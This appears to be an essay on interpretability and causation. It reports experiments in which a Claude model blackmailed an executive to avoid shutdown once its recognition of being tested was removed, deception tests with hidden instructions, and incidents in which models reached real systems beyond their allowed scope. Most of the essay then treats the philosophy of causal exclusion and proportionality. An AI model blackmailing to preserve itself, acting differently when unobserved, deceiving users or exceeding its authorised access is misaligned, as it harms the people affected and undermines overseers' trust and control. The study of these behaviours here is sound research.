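The most complete audit of such a claim used Sonnet 4.5. The model acted as an assistant with access to a company's emails and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

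Gurnee and colleagues selected words from the readouts that suggested an artificial scenario, including "simulation", "benchmark" and "experiment". They removed the directions for these words at every token, in the middle layers where the readouts are most informative. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each:

| | Normal runs | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
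| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The fall from 71% to 3% supports the label, because removing the directions almost eliminated what the model wrote about the test. The increase in blackmail attempts supports the claim that the recognition affected the model's behaviour. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since even a true rate of 2% would rarely produce no attempts in 180 independent runs.

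But the list of words was broad, and removing "fake" could also have removed doubts about whether the emails were genuine, which is not quite the same as recognising a test. Removing an equally large set of unrelated directions would show how much of the change came from general disruption.

The model still refused in the other 167 runs, mostly on ethical grounds. Recognising the test may still have played a part in its normal refusals. Ethical reasoning could have mattered only once the recognition was gone, or both could have been active all along. The experiment shows that recognition sometimes prevents blackmail, but not how often it was the reason for a refusal.

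In this audit, the model usually wrote down what the lens had shown. Recognition that the model doesn't write down is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Opus 4.6 by taking 50 random tokens from each response and generating an NLA description for each token. They counted a response if a grader found that any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The grader agreed with people on 97% of 186 descriptions.

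On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed awareness by this measure. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it was in a test. The researchers took the 4% rate in 50 ordinary coding sessions as a rough noise level. A response counts if any of 50 descriptions qualifies, so a false positive rate of 0.1% per description would produce a rate of about 5% per response.

They checked the label in two further ways. Adding a direction for being in a test raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. On eleven evaluations, rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests often lowered the measure and never raised it. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something related to tests. But both coding sessions it flagged were conversations about designing evaluations, so it can respond to tests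 as a topic when the model has no reason to think it is being tested.

The measure also missed cases. On a blackmail evaluation, it detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, probably because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage. Its absolute values are therefore unreliable, and it is better for comparing conditions. These checks mainly test whether the concept is present and correctly labelled. They don't show that silent awareness changed how Opus 4.6 behaved.

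### Tracing an improvement to ethical concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether named concepts could explain the effect of training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations relevant to the task. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on its progress after an agent had planted a fake software bug. In the other, it had a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive the user.

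The trained model was more honest in both tests. Afterwards, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" that had become more active with training. The scores below run from 0 for honest to 1 for dishonest:

| Test | Model | Normal score | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fake bug | Trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
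| Hidden instruction | Trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the fake bug test, removing the directions had no effect on the original model but made the trained one almost as dishonest as the original. This is strong evidence that the improvement depended on those directions, because general damage would probably have affected both models.

The evidence from the hidden instruction test is weaker. Removing the directions made the trained model's score 0.18 worse, but it also made the original model's score 0.10 worse. The gap between the models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the improvement from training remained. The same label therefore explains much less of the effect of training on this test than in the other setting, where it explains most of it.

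### Why Anthropic turned to root causes

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on dividing models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why the team now gives more attention to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

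One reason to look for these concepts inside a model is that its written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, and people want to know why. Lindsey notes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" or what in its context influenced its decision. A complete list of active neurons wouldn't answer these questions directly, which helps explain the team's interest in describing models at several levels of abstraction.

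The root cause of a behaviour can also lie outside the network, in its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that the model answered in Russian, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. These examples explain why the model had learned to make the mistake about the user that led it to answer in Russian.

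### What the 2026 incident investigations could establish

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

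The models' actions alone fit several explanations. A model might have believed throughout that it was in a simulation, noticed signs that the systems were real but explained them away, or known they were real and continued anyway.

If a model's written reasoning mentions such signs and then dismisses them, this is evidence that the model explained them away. But the model may have represented something else without writing it down, and the reasoning doesn't show what the model would have done if it had accepted that the systems were real.

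That question matters because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published before the company reported the fourth incident, attributed the other three to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that accepted the systems were real should have stopped if motivated reasoning made the difference, but would have continued if the willingness to cause harm was enough. One could test this by restarting a run just before the decision, in a properly isolated copy of the environment, and either strengthening the signs that the systems are real or intervening on the model's representation of a simulation.

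Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents, then widened the search to roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is evidence that such incidents were rare in the transcripts searched, but it doesn't explain why they happened.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This allows a closer comparison, because investigators can look for where these runs diverged from the other 34. A difference in the model's reasoning at that point would be a good candidate for a cause, but it could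 also be a side effect of an earlier random choice of words.

The institute had enabled internet access deliberately, so a misconfiguration can't explain its incident. In the other four incidents, the models could reach real systems only because of an accidental connection. Fixing that connection would have prevented those four, but it wouldn't change how a model behaves when someone gives it internet access on purpose.

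## Whether causes at different levels compete

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to blackmail the executive, its weights and activations completely determined the score it gave to every possible next word. If the weights and activations were enough to produce the refusal, the model's recognition that it was being tested seems to have added nothing. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion problem. Jaegwon Kim developed it in books published in 1998 and 2005 as an objection to the view that mental states are distinct from brain states but still cause behaviour.

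### The exclusion argument

An activation pattern realises a concept if having that pattern is what makes the concept present in the network. Adapted to networks from the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, Kim's argument is:

1. The network's weights and its activations at a given layer are sufficient for its output.
2. The concept is distinct from the particular activations that realise it.
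3. If an effect has a sufficient cause, it has no other cause at the same time, unless it is overdetermined.
4. Outputs are not systematically overdetermined.
5. Therefore, the concept does not cause the output.

The sufficiency premise is easier to defend for networks than for brains. The output of layer 10 at every token, together with the weights of the later layers, determines all the logits. No single head or direction is sufficient, so in this argument the concept competes with the layer's entire output.

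People who think a concept is distinct from its realiser usually reason that different states can realise the same concept. Humans and sharks can both be hungry for fish, though their neural activity differs. Similarly, many activation patterns could carry the information that Mary is the recipient. Someone could avoid the argument by identifying the concept with one exact pattern, but would then need a new concept for almost every sentence.

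The exclusion principle (premise 3) applies only to causes that occur at the same time. The activations after layer 5 and those after layer 20 can both be sufficient for an output without competing, because the earlier ones produce the later ones.

Overdetermination requires independent causes, and a concept isn't independent of the activations. It supervenes on them, meaning it can't change unless they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a picture of the Mona Lisa made by a dot-matrix printer, where the dots determine what the picture looks like.

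The argument applies to far more than concepts. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, describes how similar reasoning would make the particles in a gun, rather than the firing of the gun, the cause of a death. It would also count against activations being causes, since electrical states in computer chips realise them, and different chips can run the same model. Anyone who uses the argument to show that only neurons are real causes therefore has to explain why it doesn't apply to neurons too. Most philosophers take this as a sign that the argument proves too much, although this doesn't show which premise is false.

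### Yablo's pigeon

In his 1992 reply, Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, so by the exclusion principle its being red had no effect. That seems backwards, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes the idea precise with the notion of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target. A cause is proportional to its effect if it meets two conditions:

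- Nothing less specific that it includes screens it off.
- It screens off anything more specific that includes it.

"Scarlet" fails the first condition because it includes "red". "Coloured" fails the second because Sophie would not have pecked at a green target. "Red" passes both. Yablo suggests that a pain is included in the brain state that realises it, much as red is included in scarlet. If so, the pain and the brain state don't compete, and the pain may be the more proportional cause of a wince.

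The rule compares two candidates only when one includes the other. Yablo warns against requiring a cause to beat every other candidate. If each candidate has a 50% chance of screening off any other, the chance that no candidate qualifies is 56% with two candidates and 98% with five. In a network, the state of a late layer screens off everything in earlier layers, and the logits screen off the late layer. Under that stricter requirement, only the logits would count as causes of the predicted word.

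*Crimson brain, red mind* argues that minds and brains are not related as red is to scarlet, partly because the analogy would need a specific property such as scarlet to fall under several unrelated general ones, which it can't. The same difficulty arises for networks, where one activation vector can realise a person's name, the language of the text and its tone at once. Screening off can still apply here, but the analogy with colours no longer explains why a concept and its realiser don't compete.

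Another objection is that proportionality is too strict. Socrates died from drinking hemlock, but many other poisons would have killed him. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, points out that if causes had to be proportional, the hemlock would not count as causing his death. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a post on The Brains Blog, gives a similar case in which a 32-pound picture falls off a wall. If any picture over 20 pounds would have fallen, strict proportionality implies that weighing 32 pounds was not the cause of the fall.

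James Woodward avoids these results in *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021) by treating proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim can assert a dependence that doesn't exist, for example that Sophie would peck at any colour. It can also omit a dependence that does exist, as "scarlet" omits the other reds. Only the first error makes the claim false, so "scarlet caused the peck" is true but less informative than "red caused the peck".

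This seems right about hemlock, but it weakens proportionality as a reply to Kim. If red and scarlet are both causes, they still violate the exclusion principle, and we need another reason to reject it. McDonnell draws the same conclusion. Proportionality may help identify the best explanation, but Kim's argument is about causation.

### Changing a concept without changing its realiser

Woodward's own theory of causation, interventionism, supports a different reply. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y with the other relevant variables held fixed. Any effect the intervention has on Y must go through X. Otherwise, someone could change both a barometer and the weather and conclude that barometers cause storms.

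Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that these conditions support Kim. An intervention on the concept would have to change it while holding the activations fixed, because they also cause the output. This is impossible because the concept supervenes on the activations. No legitimate intervention on the concept exists, so the theory implies that the concept causes nothing. Baumgartner doesn't accept that conclusion, and takes the argument to show that either the theory or the assumption that the concept is distinct from the activations needs to change.

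Woodward replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its realiser at the same time, and that the realiser is not a confounder. Air pressure is a confounder for barometers and storms because it affects them by separate routes, so one can break the barometer without affecting the storm. One cannot similarly separate a concept from the activations that realise it.

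Interpretability researchers already let lower-level variables change when they intervene on a higher-level one. To swap "John" for "Mary" inside a network, for example, they have to change some activations. Baumgartner's condition would rule out this experiment because it requires holding those activations fixed. It would also rule out patching an attention head, since every number in the head's output would have to stay the same.

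Letting the realisers vary creates a new problem, which Blanchard illustrates with a court. Three judges vote, and the court convicts only if all three vote to convict. Voting to convict makes the first judge nervous, and the verdict has no effect on this because the judge doesn't know it. However, one way to change the verdict from guilty to not guilty is to change the first judge's vote, which also removes the nervousness. Woodward's revised definition therefore counts the verdict as a cause of the nervousness.

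The same mistake is possible in a network. Suppose that a concept is present only when three units are active, and that the output depends only on the first unit. Researchers who remove the concept by switching off the first unit will see the output change, and may attribute the output to the concept rather than to that unit.

Varying the votes without changing the verdict would expose the mistake. Seven combinations of votes lead to "not guilty", and the first judge votes to convict in three of them, so nervousness varies even when the verdict stays the same. Blanchard notes that a proportionality requirement would exclude the verdict as a cause, but rejects the requirement for reasons like those about the hemlock. Blanchard considers the question of how interventionism should treat wholes and parts still open.

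### When the higher-level cause excludes the lower one

List and Menzies (2008) argue in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one depends on the case. On their account, F causes G if F makes a difference to G. This requires that G is present in the most similar situations where F is present, and absent in the most similar situations where F is absent.

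McDonnell compares Sophie with Alice, a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet. Suppose that crimson targets are also available:

| Pigeon | Candidate cause | Does she peck whenever it is present? | Does she refrain whenever it is absent? | Makes a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie | Red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sophie | Scarlet | Yes | No, she pecks at crimson | No |
| Alice | Red | No, she ignores crimson | Yes | No |
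| Alice | Scarlet | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For Alice, the more specific property excludes the general one, as Kim's argument would suggest. For Sophie, the exclusion is downward, so red is the cause and scarlet is not. Scarlet is still sufficient for Sophie's peck, so downward exclusion is compatible with the premise that the lower level is sufficient, but it denies that being sufficient makes something a cause.

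The result depends on what would have replaced the scarlet target. If the only other targets were green, removing scarlet would have stopped Sophie from pecking, and both red and scarlet would make a difference. McDonnell doubts that ordinary causal judgements depend on such details, which the story leaves out.

An experimenter who ablates an activation in a network chooses what replaces it. Setting the activation to zero may remove both a concept and the pattern that realises it, while substituting another pattern that realises the same concept removes only the original pattern. Two ablations of the same activation could therefore lead to different conclusions about which level makes the difference to the output.

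Backup causes are harder for List and Menzies's account to handle. Suppose that Billy would have thrown the rock if Suzy hadn't. The window would then have broken without Suzy's throw, but not if neither child had thrown. By their conditions, the cause was "a child's throw" and not Suzy's throw, even though Suzy threw the rock. For a network with a primary unit and a backup that stayed silent, the conditions would likewise wrongly imply that the cause was "one of the two units" and not the primary.

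One could hold Billy's inaction fixed, as researchers do with witnesses. McDonnell asks what would then justify treating the pigeon case differently, since holding the absence of crimson fixed would make scarlet a cause too. The difference may be that Suzy's and Billy's throws are separate events that could both happen, while scarlet and crimson are alternative colours of one target. This would also explain why a backup head is not just another realiser of the primary head's activity.

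Woodward rejects downward exclusion altogether because he doesn't think causes have to be proportional. On his view, both the concept and the pattern can be causes, and the remaining question is which one better explains how the output depends on the network's state.

### Swapping realisers

In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, Woodward describes when a few higher-level variables can replace many lower-level ones. Once one has fixed the higher-level variables, further changes to the lower-level ones should make no difference to the effect. For a concept in a network, this suggests a test:

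1. Decide which activation patterns realise each value of the concept, without using the output to sort them.
2. Replace a pattern with another that realises the same value, and measure the output.
3. Replace it with a pattern that realises a different value, and measure the output again.

If the output changes in step 3 but not in step 2, the concept is the better-fitting cause.

Suppose that part of a network has four possible states. In m₁ and m₂ it represents Mary as the recipient, and in j₁ and j₂ it represents John. The table gives the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" for each state in five imaginary networks. It also shows how much of the variance the concept accounts for if all four states are equally common:

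| Network | m₁ | m₂ | j₁ | j₂ | Share due to the concept | Better-fitting cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 100% | The recipient |
| B | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 33% | The specific pattern m₁ |
| C | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 0% | Something m₁ and j₁ share, such as a name's position |
| D | 4 | 3 | −3 | −4 | 98% | The recipient for which name wins, and the pattern as well for the margin |
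| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No variance | Neither |

Network A resembles Sophie, and network B resembles Alice. Replacing m₁ with j₁ changes the preferred name from Mary to John in both, so this swap alone can't distinguish the networks. Replacing m₁ with m₂ can, because it changes the answer only in B.

Network D shows that the answer can depend on which outcome is being explained. The recipient determines which name the model scores higher, but the specific pattern affects the margin. *Autonomy generalised* allows for such cases by treating a higher level's autonomy as partial when only some lower-level details matter.

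The hand-built equality network that Geiger and colleagues discuss is an example of D. If the second pair of inputs matches, changing the difference between the first pair from 1 to 2 raises the output number from 0.01 to 0.02. The answer is still "false" because both numbers are above zero. Changing the difference to 0 makes the answer "true". Whether the first pair matches is therefore the better-fitting cause of the answer, while the exact difference helps determine the output number.

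Adding more realisers can change the conclusion, because the same network can fail when two inputs are very far apart. In those cases, whether the pair matches no longer determines the network's answer. A test on similar sentences could miss this kind of failure in a language model.

The test becomes too easy if patterns are grouped by the output they produce. In network B, m₂, j₁ and j₂ could be grouped together because they all lead to "John", but then swaps within the group could never change the preferred name. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, finds a similar defect in one attempt to improve proportionality. That attempt favours explanations so high-level that they are nearly empty, like explaining "Mary" by saying that the network was in a state that produces "Mary". Sorting the patterns before looking at the output avoids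 this problem.

In real activations, two patterns that represent the same recipient may also represent different tones or languages. If swapping them changes the output, the cause might be the tone or language instead of the recipient. Researchers therefore have to swap only the part that carries the recipient, and the result depends on whether they have identified that part correctly. Among existing methods, causal scrubbing comes closest to step 2 of the test, and interchange interventions come closest to step 3.

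### Causal emergence

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues made a stronger claim, that a higher-level description can have more causal power than the lower-level description of the same system. They called this causal emergence and measured it with effective information. To calculate it, one sets the system to each of its states equally often and asks how much the chosen state reveals about what happens next:

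effective information = (uncertainty about the next state overall) − (average uncertainty once one knows the chosen state).

Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits.

Take a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to one of those three, each with a probability of 1/3. From state 4 it always stays in state 4. If one sets all four states equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so the overall uncertainty is 2 bits. The uncertainty after choosing state 1, 2 or 3 is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and after choosing state 4 it is zero. The average is 1.19 bits, so

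effective information of the four states = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

Now combine states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. Setting A and B equally often gives

effective information of the two groups = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The coarser description scores higher because it leaves out the random movement among the first three states. On Hoel's view, it therefore captures more of the system's causal structure.

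The comparison changes the interventions as well as the description. Setting the four states equally often puts the system in A 75% of the time, while setting the groups equally often puts it there 50% of the time. With the same interventions at both levels, the difference disappears:

| Interventions | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
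| A and B equally often, with the first three states sharing A's half equally | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. For any fixed set of interventions, in this example or any other, merging states can't increase the information about what happens next.

The example gives no reason to think that the groups have causal power that the four states lack. One can defend the comparison on the grounds that someone who studies groups would naturally vary them evenly. But the higher score then shows only that those experiments are more informative on average, and the same interventions are equally informative when described state by state.

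Choosing the interventions would be even harder in a language model. Activations are continuous, so researchers would have to choose a range for each one before they could set every state equally often. An even spread over the neurons' ranges usually won't be even over the ranges of another set of directions, and most of the resulting vectors would never occur with real text. Using activations from real prompts avoids unnatural states, but makes the score depend on which prompts are chosen.

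*Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) applies a related measure, causal specificity, to the debate about levels. Specificity is how closely different values of a cause correspond to different values of its effect. Gebharter considers it much more informative than proportionality about whether higher-level causes can be autonomous. The four-state networks show why the two measures can differ. In D, knowing the exact pattern gives complete control over the logit difference, while knowing the recipient gives only partial control.

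### Metaphysics and claims about networks

Most philosophers who write about interpretability reject the idea that lower levels are privileged. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers can take a mechanistic approach without treating lower-level mechanisms as more important or more real. They also question whether feature splitting is a problem, since it looks like one mainly to researchers who expect a single correct set of features.

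In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner criticise attempts to settle what a model can do by saying that it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. They call this the re-description fallacy. The description may be true, but it doesn't show how the network's parts are organised to produce a particular behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes a similar point about complete knowledge of a network's arithmetic.

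Geiger and colleagues explain how a concept can matter without being a separate cause alongside the activations. On the account they use, part of a network represents something if it carries information about that thing, the network uses the information, and the part can misrepresent the thing. What the part represents depends largely on its causal role. Saying that the network represents Mary as the recipient therefore describes what some of its activations do.

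Kim could accept most of this. Someone who believes only the lowest level has real causal power can still agree that concepts are useful for grouping states and predicting behaviour. They and someone who believes concepts are causes would also expect the same result from every swap in the four-state networks. Experiments on networks therefore can't settle the general question about causation.

Deciding whether causes at different levels compete in general would not settle which description fits a particular network. In slides for a talk, Woodward holds that the appropriate level is always an empirical matter and that a lower one is not always better. Removing the directions related to tests in Sonnet 4.5 led to some blackmail attempts, whether or not Kim is right. Replacing the original activations with different ones that also represent a test would show whether recognising the test mattered,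 or only the particular way the model represented it.
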